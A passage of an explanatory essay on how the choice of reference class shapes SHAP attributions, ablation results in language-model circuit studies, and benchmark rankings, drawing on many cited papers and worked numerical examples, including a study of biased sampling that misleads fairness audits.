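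For the same dataset, a background that ignores how common different values are can produce misleading attributions. When Merrick and Taly drew every feature value with equal probability, nearly all of the attribution went to capital gains, at −0.79. The person had no capital gains, but neither did more than 90% of the people in the data. Drawing evenly from the whole range of possible gains produced a background in which almost everyone had some.

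### Comparing applicants with similar people

Approved applicants may still be a poor comparison for someone who wants to know how to get a loan. A renter with a new account may learn little from being compared with homeowners who have had accounts for decades. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing a separate background for each applicant, made up of similar people who got the opposite prediction. The paper uses the 100 such people in the training data who are nearest to the applicant.

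Suppose the approved applicants most similar to the applicant in the bank example have an average income of 60 and an average of 0.4 missed payments. Their average score is 26, so the attributions are −5 for income and −6 for missed payments. Both features still count against the applicant, but missed payments now matter more, as they did in the comparison with all applicants. The bank might advise this applicant to work on their payment record first.

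Albini and colleagues tested the idea on two loan datasets and one wine-quality dataset. They simulated people who changed their most important features in the direction given by the explanation, and measured how far they had to go before the model's decision changed. Backgrounds of similar people did better on all three datasets than usual backgrounds such as the whole training set or everyone with the opposite prediction. The advantage tended to grow when the simulated people could change more features.

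However, some of the improvement may have come from a second difference between the methods. The new method gave each person their own direction for each feature, while the usual ones had to use a single direction for everyone. The assumption about how people respond is also strong, since a real applicant can't always raise their income as easily as a computer can change the number.

Separate backgrounds make explanations harder to compare. Suppose another applicant has an income of 90 and many missed payments, and is compared with similar approved applicants whose average income is 100. This person's income attribution is −5, the same as for the applicant who earns 50. A regulator checking whether the bank treats income consistently would be better off with one background for everyone.

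### Averages that match no real case

The average approved applicant in the bank example has 0.2 missed payments, which no real applicant could have. This doesn't matter there, because the formula gives the same result whether we average the approved applicants and then calculate a score, or score each applicant and then average the scores. Most AI models are more complex, and for them the two results can differ.

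Suppose the bank instead deducts 20 points from anyone with two or more missed payments. Half of its applicants have none and the other half have four, so the average is two. Our applicant has one missed payment and gets no deduction. A hypothetical person with the average record would lose 20 points, so using that person as the baseline gives our applicant an attribution of 20 points. The real applicants lose 10 points on average, so using them as the baseline gives an attribution of only 10.

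The same problem affects integrated gradients, another common attribution method. It averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's distance from the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients to a neural network that forecasts the Lorenz system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. Integrated gradients and SHAP gave similar results when both used the system's average state as the baseline, which suggests that the shared baseline mattered more than the difference between the methods.

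Higgs and colleagues warn that an average state may never occur, especially when there are many variables. A weather model trained on realistic states may behave strangely on an average one, so the attributions would partly reflect behaviour that is irrelevant to any forecast. They suggest alternatives to the average, such as a reference forecast or another member of the same set of forecasts. Even with these alternatives, the straight line between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones.

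For SHAP, a sample of real cases is usually better background data than their average, because each case is a possible person. Mixing features from two people can still produce impossible combinations.

### Variation from one sample to the next

Using real cases introduces sampling error. Running a model on every combination of features and every background case takes a lot of computing, so some parts of the SHAP software automatically pick 100 cases at random from any larger background. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the 95% confidence interval for the time-of-day attribution was −36 to 15 with a sample of 100 and 0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

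Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters for the lists of top features that people usually see. They explained each prediction five times, with a new background sample of 100 each time, while keeping the model fixed. The results varied widely between datasets. For one type of neural network, the percentages of people whose top feature was not the same in all five runs were

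- 8.1% on a German credit dataset with 988 people,
- 11.4% on a diabetes dataset with 392 people, and
- 67.7% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, any two runs had a 43% chance of disagreeing about the top feature. The attributions changed little by the study's measure of distance, but when several features have similar attributions, a small change can reorder them. A bank that must give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision might give different reasons depending on when it ran the software.

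In the most striking case, a model gave a German applicant a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk. One run listed credit amount, number of existing loans and loan length as the top three features. Another listed savings, checking account status and credit history. For the typical person in that dataset, though, three features were each in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The background caused only some of the variation. SHAP may also sample which combinations of features to try, and Hwang and colleagues couldn't fully control this. On the German data, which has 16 features, the top three features for the neural networks still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons when every run used the whole training set as background. Give Me Some Credit has only 10 features, so the software can try every combination, and the background sample was probably the main cause of variation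 there.

Larger background samples make the top-ranked features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases as the background reduced this share to almost zero.

Summarizing the background data can also make the results stable, but it may change what they mean. Hwang and colleagues replaced the background with 100 representative points, chosen by a standard clustering method, and repeated runs agreed much more often. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The summary was a different reference distribution from the full background, so the more stable results explained predictions relative to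 a slightly different baseline.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

The diabetes result might suggest that the choice of background hardly matters as long as it matches the training data, and this is largely right about sampling error. If two analysts both compare a patient with the whole training population, their explanations should be almost the same.

But it doesn't show that the training population is the right one. The runs agreed because they all used the same 313 people. Explanations that compared a patient only with people without diabetes could also agree with each other while differing from the earlier ones. Training data also isn't always a neutral choice. A lender often knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so the repayment records used to train a model may include few rejected applicants. Using those records as the background would then amount to comparing everyone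 with past borrowers.

The choice may also matter little because it may not affect people's decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight ways of filling in absent features. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews, some with no explanation. None of the eight methods reliably made their decisions more accurate.

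The method of filling in absent features affected how people judged the explanations. Drawing each absent feature separately, which breaks every link between features, raised by about 50%, relative to the average, the odds that participants would rate an explanation as clear. A baseline of zero lowered those odds by more than 40%. Conditional filling raised the odds of greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but did not improve accuracy.

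These results are a reason not to choose a background by asking users which explanation they like. They don't show that the choice is harmless, because participants could see the model's score when they judged cases. A rejected applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt or look for a better-paid job has to rely much more on the explanation. In the study, a contrastive background limited to cases with particular model outputs scored well on several technical measures, but participants found it confusing. All eight methods used the same interface, so the contrastive background might have done better with one that named the comparison group more prominently.

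### Biased samples in an audit

Because an explanation depends on its background data, someone can change the explanation without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji et al., 2022) describes a company that wants to hide how much its model relies on a sensitive feature such as sex or race. An auditor knows that the model favours one group. To find out why, the auditor uses one group as the background and explains the predictions for the other. The attributions add up to the difference between the groups' average scores and show how much of that difference comes directly from the sensitive feature.

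Laberge and colleagues studied an auditor who lacks a company's full data and has to rely on samples that the company provides. They found that a biased background sample could greatly reduce the apparent importance of the sensitive feature. In 46 attacks on models trained on four datasets, the median reduction was about 90% for two datasets, including one of COMPAS records in which the sensitive feature was race, and about 50% for the other two. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the bias. In one example with income data, sex went from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative.

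The attack didn't make the models fairer or hide the gap between the groups, which the auditor had already measured. The attributions must still add up to roughly that gap, so reducing the share for sex or race increases the share for other features. This is especially misleading because the company can argue that the gap comes from legitimate differences such as experience or qualifications.

The auditor could reproduce the company's numbers exactly and still be wrong, since both would be using the same biased sample. It would be better for the auditor to choose the background cases at random from the full records. If privacy rules prevent this, a trusted third party could draw the sample. These precautions would also protect against honest mistakes, such as sending only the most recent or most complete records.

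### When dependence on the background is a defect

The attack and the bank example both change an explanation by changing the background, but only the attack is a fault. The bank changed its estimand, the quantity it wanted to measure. Its two explanations answer different questions, so an attribution that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of them. The audit was meant to answer a single question, about the difference between two whole groups, so its estimand stayed the same and the company's biased sample gave a wrong estimate of it.

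The variation that Hwang and colleagues found between random samples is also a defect, though an unintended one, because a rejected applicant has no reason to care which 100 people the software happened to pick. The bank can reduce this error with a larger sample and report the remaining uncertainty. If the top two features keep changing places, saying that they matter about equally would be more accurate than putting either one first.

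A larger sample won't help if the background doesn't fit the question. According to Albini and colleagues, US credit rules require lenders to explain an automated rejection by the key factors that contributed to it. Telling our applicant that an income of 50 was worth +5 points would be correct as a comparison with everyone who applied, but useless as a reason for the rejection. Approved applicants are a better background for explaining a rejection. For advice on what to change, approved applicants with similar records are probably better still. A developer looking for errors in the model may learn more from a background of everyone who is likely to apply.

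These purposes leave some room for judgment. "Similar" applicants might be the nearest 10 or the nearest 100, and the bank could measure similarity with or without age. Albini and colleagues found that the best number of neighbours varied between datasets. If the bank tries several reasonable versions and income counts against the applicant in all of them, it can give income as a reason with some confidence. If income counts against the applicant in only half of them, the bank should say which people it used for the comparison, and the applicant should be wary of treating the result as a fact about the model alone. (Researchers face a similar choice when they replace activity inside a neural network to see what a component does.)

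## Replacement values in experiments on network components

To find out what one part of a language model does, researchers often switch it off and measure how the model's output changes, a method called ablation. The part may be a single neuron or a larger component such as an attention head, which moves information between words in a prompt. On each prompt the component produces numbers, its activity, which later parts of the model take as input. Those later parts still need some input when the component is off, so the researcher has to choose a replacement activity. The measured effect compares the component's original activity with that replacement, much as a Shapley value compares an applicant with the background data.

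### Four replacements

Suppose a component has an activity of 4 on some prompt and feeds the output with a weight of 3. Then

measured effect = 3 × (4 − replacement activity).

Suppose a component has an activity of 4 on a prompt and adds 3 times its activity to the output. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, so the measured effect is 12. Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over a reference set of prompts. If the average over similar prompts is 3.5, the effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Both figures are correct, because the component adds 12 to the output but only 1.5 more than it usually adds on similar prompts. The result of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. If the component's average over ordinary text is 1, using that average gives an effect of 3 × 3 = 9.

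Resample ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity on one other prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions, averaged over the prompts for a task. If damage means the squared change in the output, the best constant for the similar prompts here is the component's average activity over them, 3.5.

| Replacement | Effect in the example | Question it answers |
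|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12 | What does the component add compared with no activity at all? |
| Mean over similar prompts | 1.5 | What does it add beyond its usual contribution on these prompts? |
| Another prompt, with activity 2 | 6 | What changes if the component acts as it would on the other prompt? |
| Best constant | 1.5 | How well could the model do the task without information from this component? |

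The mean and the best constant agree here only because the output is a simple multiple of the activity. In a real model, later components respond in more complicated ways, and all four methods can give different results.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a set of components that they think carries out a particular task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

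The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The paper traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, the heads find the names, discount the one that appears twice and copy the other.

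"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is the same in every prompt, so the choice of reference set determines how much of the task the circuit has to do. The paper rejects zero ablation because later components may rely on the average activity as a fixed offset, and because zeroing gave noisy results.

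Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Ann and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These have the same grammar as the task's own prompts but no single right answer. One name appears twice in all of the task's prompts, so an average over them would still carry the information that a name was repeated, and the ablated components would still help with the task. The researchers also averaged separately within each of their 15 sentence templates, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

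### How the faithfulness score moved

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and calculated

faithfulness = 100 × circuit's average preference ÷ full model's average preference.

The circuit scored 87%. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, and a negative score would mean that the circuit favored the wrong name.

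Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Resampling from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The scores from averaging rose steadily as the set of prompts grew.

These two results may have the same cause. Resampling is like using a reference set of one prompt, whose names can push the model towards a wrong answer. The original average used only about seven prompts per template, so particular names probably still affected it, and their effects would cancel out in a larger set. If so, the effect of the set's size is a sampling error, like the variation between random background samples in SHAP, and a larger set is better. Using prompts with two names instead of three would be a different kind of change, because the circuit would then have less to compute.

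Other choices also changed the score. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections between components, at the word positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. They thought this test best matched the original hypothesis. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Scores were also higher for sentences that mentioned the repeated name first, so the score depends on the mix of test sentences as well as the reference set.

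The score also depended on whether the division came before or after the averaging. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. The first method weights each prompt by the full model's preference, while the second counts all prompts equally, including those where the model barely has a preference. On a few real prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

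Another test by Miller and colleagues shows how removing information differs from supplying wrong information. A model had to say which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced the whole model's activity with averages, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right. A low score under resampling can therefore result from wrong information in the replacement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger model, where activity from a prompt with a different answer reduced accuracy more than zeros or averages did.

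### Two correct circuits for one model

Miller and colleagues tested whether these methods are all imperfect ways of finding the same true circuit. They used a tiny model that software had built from a known program, so there was no doubt about how it worked. At each position in a string of characters, the model outputs the proportion of x's so far.

One of the model's connections only passes along the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information and the model fails. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, even though everyone agrees on what the model does.

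This had already caused a misleading result. An earlier study had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits against an answer key. The methods used resampling but the answer key used zero ablation, and no method fully matched it. All three matched perfectly when Miller and colleagues based the answer key on resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on connections.

Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation to study how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one. Mean ablation seems right for the second purpose. But zero ablation is a crude way to find what makes GPT-2 output a name, because it also removes everything else the prompts have in common, such as their grammar. Averaging over sentences with similar grammar that don't end with a name might be a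 better test.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do damage by deleting information the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the first kind of damage shows how much the task depends on the component, so they look for the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals. They start from the mean and adjust it step by step.

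A replacement chosen without regard to the prompt does at least as much damage on average as the best constant. If the replacement is random, its average damage is a weighted average of the damage done by different constants, each of which does at least as much as the best one.

For the median component in the name task, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing. The 33.0% figure is for a mean over the task's own prompts. With a mean over prompts with random names, it was 31.7%, so the choice between these two reference sets made little difference for the typical component.

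Optimal ablation also made the hand-built circuit look much better. Under the other methods, smaller circuits found by computer did about 85% less damage than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had made earlier scores too pessimistic.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, and that the chosen constants might activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex.

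The best constant also depends on the prompts used to choose it. If "Mary" were the right answer to every prompt, replacing a component's output with a constant that signalled "Mary" would barely reduce performance, so a component that finds the right name would look useless. Researchers who use optimal ablation still have to choose the prompts, even though they don't have to choose the replacement by hand.

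### Which conclusions survive a change of replacement

The choice of replacement affects some findings more than others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition and science questions. They asked whether a task's circuit was consistent, meaning that the same parts recurred across examples, and specific, meaning that ablating it hurt that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits did.

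Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific, while the opposite was true of circuits made of individual neurons. Their main experiments used zero ablation, and they then repeated the experiments, replacing the ablated activity with its average over altered versions of the prompts that had different answers. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's, for each of their two circuit-finding methods (EAP-IG and RelP).

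| Circuits | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between components and neurons clearly held under both replacements, and the accuracy losses under the two were closely correlated (0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons). Some individual results changed more. For one Llama model, the gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

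This check covered only part of the process, because Li and Subramani tested the same circuits both times and did not search for new ones with a different replacement value. The consistency result didn't depend on zero ablation, because it came from comparing the circuits found for different examples.

Smaller effects can depend more on the choice of replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. Under resampling, connections found only for words of a certain frequency helped 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more with those words than with others, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. The advantage almost disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation, so they concluded that it was probably a product of resampling.

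Changing the replacement value changed the result of the statistical test, but this doesn't show that the original effect was false. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. In the same three models, the estimated advantage under mean ablation was about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling but too uncertain to be significant.

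A better experiment can sometimes make results depend less on the replacement value. GPT-2's name circuit has backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding the backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A method that accounts for what other heads are doing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacement values tried.

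### Is any replacement neutral?

There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement value for a model, though it is the natural candidate. The mean seems safer, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows why it can also fail on individual prompts.

They studied how models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. They treated a neuron that helps with this judgment as neutral when its activity is midway between its values on the true and false statements. Suppose the activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Replacing the 4 with an overall mean of 3.5 removes only half of the signal for "true". Replacing it with zero goes past the midpoint and produces a signal for "false" three times as strong as the false statement does.

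In another pair, the neuron's activity is 4.1 for the true statement and 3.9 for the false one. The false statement's activity is 0.1 below the midpoint of 4, while the same mean of 3.5 is 0.5 below it, or five times as far. Mean ablation therefore sends a strong signal for "false" on this pair, although the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements. Ahmad and colleagues found that if the reference set is balanced between true and false statements, the mean is roughly neutral on average but not for every pair.

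Some later parts of the model normally counteract the neuron's effect, and they do so less as its signal weakens. This can look as if the model is repairing itself after the ablation. Of 81 later parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the change in the signal. Studies that use zero ablation and studies that use mean ablation may therefore report different amounts of self-repair in the same model.

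The midpoint is a good neutral value for studying how a neuron separates a particular true statement from a particular false one, but it is not neutral for other purposes. If the neuron is also more active on statements than on questions, the midpoint between two statements still contains that signal, so a researcher studying how the model recognises questions would need a different pair of prompts.

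## The population of tasks behind a benchmark score

Benchmark scores depend on a reference class in a simpler way than attributions or ablation results do, because a score is just an average over tasks. If the tasks fall into types, then

score = sum over task types of (share of tasks of that type) × (success rate on that type).

Changing the shares changes each model's score, and it may also put a different model first.

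### Which model is better?

Model A, from the invented example, solves 90% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. Suppose model B solves 70% of short tasks and 50% of long ones. If s is the share of short tasks, A scores 20 + 70s and B scores 50 + 20s, so

A's lead = 50s − 30 percentage points.

A leads only when more than 60% of the tasks are short. A wins by 76 to 66 on the test with 80% short tasks, and B wins by 54 to 34 on the test with 20% short tasks, so two evaluators could publish opposite rankings even if they both measured both models without error.

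"The better model" is therefore incomplete here, just as "the probability that Smith reaches 61" is. Once a company specifies its own mix of tasks, it can work out which model is better, though the difference may not matter much. If between 55% and 65% of its tasks are short, the two scores differ by at most 2.5 points, and it might as well choose on price. It could also use both models, an option that can't be seen from the overall scores. With 60% short tasks, each model alone scores 62%, but sending the short tasks to A and the long ones to B would solve 74%.

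Some comparisons don't depend on the mix. A third model that solved 95% of short tasks and 55% of long ones would beat A and B on any mix, as long as all three took the same test. But it would score 63% on the test with mostly long tasks, lower than A's 76% on the other test. So comparing scores from different benchmarks can be misleading even when one model is better at both kinds of task.

### Questions as a sample

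A score's uncertainty depends on whether it estimates benchmark accuracy, which covers a fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a benchmark has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, and model A attempts each once. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is 3.2 points, which reflects only how much A's results would vary if it attempted the same tasks again. The standard error for generalized accuracy is the 4.3 points calculated earlier, because it also allows for a different draw of tasks. Ten attempts at each task would reduce the first standard error to 1.0 point but have much less effect on the second.

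Many evaluators instead divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. As NIST points out, this gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, this method gives 4.3 points.

The full report, NIST AI 800-3, is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). It recommends a method from other fields, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

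log-odds of a correct answer = system's ability − question's difficulty,

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and p is the chance of a correct answer. For example, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. Averaging a system's chances over that distribution gives its generalized accuracy.

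Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the language models, which would have scored higher on a version with less chemistry. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models, so a test built from questions labelled "hard" might not be especially hard for AI.

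The method can also distinguish between tasks with the same average score. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that results on the table problems varied more between questions than results on the logic problems, but varied less when a model answered the same question again. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favor new questions for the table problems and repeated attempts for the logic problems.

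The narrower intervals require more assumptions. The simple formula above gives each question the same difficulty for every model, which wouldn't work for models A and B. Long tasks are harder than short ones by 3.6 units of log-odds for A but by only 0.8 for B. A single ability score for each model would omit the difference that makes their ranking depend on the mix of tasks. An analyst can add terms for such differences, but only after noticing which types of task matter.

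The top model on a leaderboard is usually there partly because the sampled questions happened to suit it, so its score tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again on each set. They applied this method to the 173 models then on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks. Two models tied for first with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The data couldn't settle the order of the thirteen models in the top tier.

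The correction of 0.9 points is often larger than the gaps between leading models. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were less than 0.9 points. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent draws, which may be wrong if several come from the same software project. Xu and colleagues found that their corrections were broadly similar when they resampled the tasks in ways that accounted for shared projects.

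### A sample of what?

All these calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of some population, but benchmark builders rarely draw them that way. They usually collect questions from exams, websites or software projects, or pay people to write them, and then throw out the ones that fail their checks.

A modest definition of the population behind a benchmark score is all the questions the same builders might have produced by the same process. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define it roughly this way for tests of AI agents. They warn that a benchmark may predict results on new tasks of the same kind and still not represent all real uses.

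Even this population is hard to sample twice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. Its builders found images through web search engines, paid workers to label them and removed images on which the workers disagreed. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the same procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, though their order stayed the same. More accurate models had smaller drops, which would not be expected if the models had merely adapted to the old test, so the researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images. A confidence interval for generalized accuracy, computed from the original images, would not have included this drop, because it assumes that new images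 come from exactly the same population.

A benchmark's builders also decide how much each kind of task counts toward the score. ImageNet's test had 1,000 categories of image, and its builders included 90 breeds of dog to make it harder. This is a sensible way to test fine distinctions, but it makes dogs 9% of the categories, a larger share than in most people's use of image recognition.

### What people ask on LMArena

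The population behind LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is easier to identify. It consists of the prompts that visitors to the website choose to send. Visitors compare two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the one they prefer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and voters still chose a winner for 79% of those. Another 205 were versions of a popular trick question about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". This is a population of real users, but many are programmers and some are just testing the models. A company that runs a travel website has little reason to weight tasks the same way.

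Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking of models with the overall ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage. It was 0.70 for web design code and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

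Some of these differences must be noise, because each category has far fewer votes than the whole dataset. But minimax-m1 won 138 of its 168 decisive votes in mathematics, which is far too many to be luck. The category results also fit the idea that a model can be very good at something few visitors ask for without ranking much higher overall.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose their own categories and weights, but reweighting can't correct mistakes in the votes. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was right, voters who picked a winner chose that answer only 74% of the time. Anyone who wants correct answers needs a different scoring rule, whatever mix of prompts they use.

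### Simulated test sets

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) measured how much the mix matters by building test sets with different mixes from the same pool of questions. The pool, BenchHub, contains about 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks. A language model labelled each question by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it concerns a particular culture. It got the subject right in 87% of checked cases.

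The labels show that benchmarks with similar aims can have different contents. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, but more than half of those in both MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and MixEval, which selects benchmark questions to resemble what users ask. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that was as good in Korean as in English on every subject could therefore score differently on the two tests, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it was better in one language.

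For the main experiment, the researchers tested 15 models with openly available weights. They drew 100 samples of 1,000 questions in each of four ways: at random, by subject category, in MixEval's proportions and in Chatbot Arena's proportions. A model's average accuracy typically varied between the four schemes by 3.4 points in English (at most 5.0) and 5.0 points in Korean (at most 7.3).

The researchers also compared each model's ranks under every pair of schemes, and found a statistically significant difference in 53% of the comparisons in English and 54% in Korean. These percentages exaggerate the instability, because with 100 test sets for each scheme, the test can detect a shift of less than one place. The researchers accept that the broad order of the models may stay the same.

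Rankings on single subjects differed more. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% swapped places between science and the art-and-sports category. The typical model's best and worst subject ranks were five places apart. Hardly anyone needs a model only for art and sports, so these comparisons are extreme, but they show how far the overall ranking could move if the weights changed enough.

The changes were smaller for two realistic uses. When the researchers selected questions to suit a legal chatbot, the top two models on a general test swapped places. When they selected questions for a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two stayed the same and a different model came third. In both cases, a buyer relying on the general test would have chosen one of the two best models.

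### Scaffolds and clusters of tasks

An agent's benchmark score depends on the scaffold (the software around the model) as well as on the tasks. A buyer who will use the same scaffold as the leaderboard can treat the model and scaffold as one system. But a claim that one model is a better agent than another should hold for other scaffolds too, so the evaluator has to average over a population of scaffolds.

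Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They calculated the reliability of each ranking, which is the share of the variation in results that reflects what the ranking is supposed to measure. For a ranking of models, the formula is

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/a + R/(t × a)),

where t is the number of tasks and a is the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models, T measures how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task, S measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining variation.

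Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 4 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.62. With unlimited tasks it rises only to 0.67, because the S/a term stays the same. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.74.

Results on the real leaderboards were similar. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models, but from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. A leaderboard can therefore be excellent for choosing which system to buy even if it is a poor guide to which model is stronger.

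The figures for models are rough because most of the benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. This uncertainty is another reason to test more scaffolds before making claims about the models.

Tasks from one benchmark also form a cluster because they share a subject, a set of tools and a grading method, so a model that suits the benchmark has an advantage on all of them. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates of general ability also matched rankings on four other benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did. Three of those checks used only six or seven models, so the evidence is encouraging but not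 strong. Spreading the tasks out helps only if the claim is about agents' work in general, and a buyer who wants an agent to fill in web forms would learn more from testing it on more web forms.

### Rankings that depend on the other models

Some leaderboards rank models by mean win rate, the share of the other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. The result therefore depends on another reference class, the models included in the leaderboard.

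Suppose a leaderboard has two benchmarks of short tasks and one of long tasks. When it lists only models A and B, A wins on both short-task benchmarks and B wins on the long one, so A's mean win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Then someone adds models C and D. Both solve 60% of short tasks, C solves 30% of long ones, and D solves 40%. Both are worse than B on all three benchmarks but better than A on long tasks.

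| Model | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved | Win rate with A and B only | Win rate with all four |
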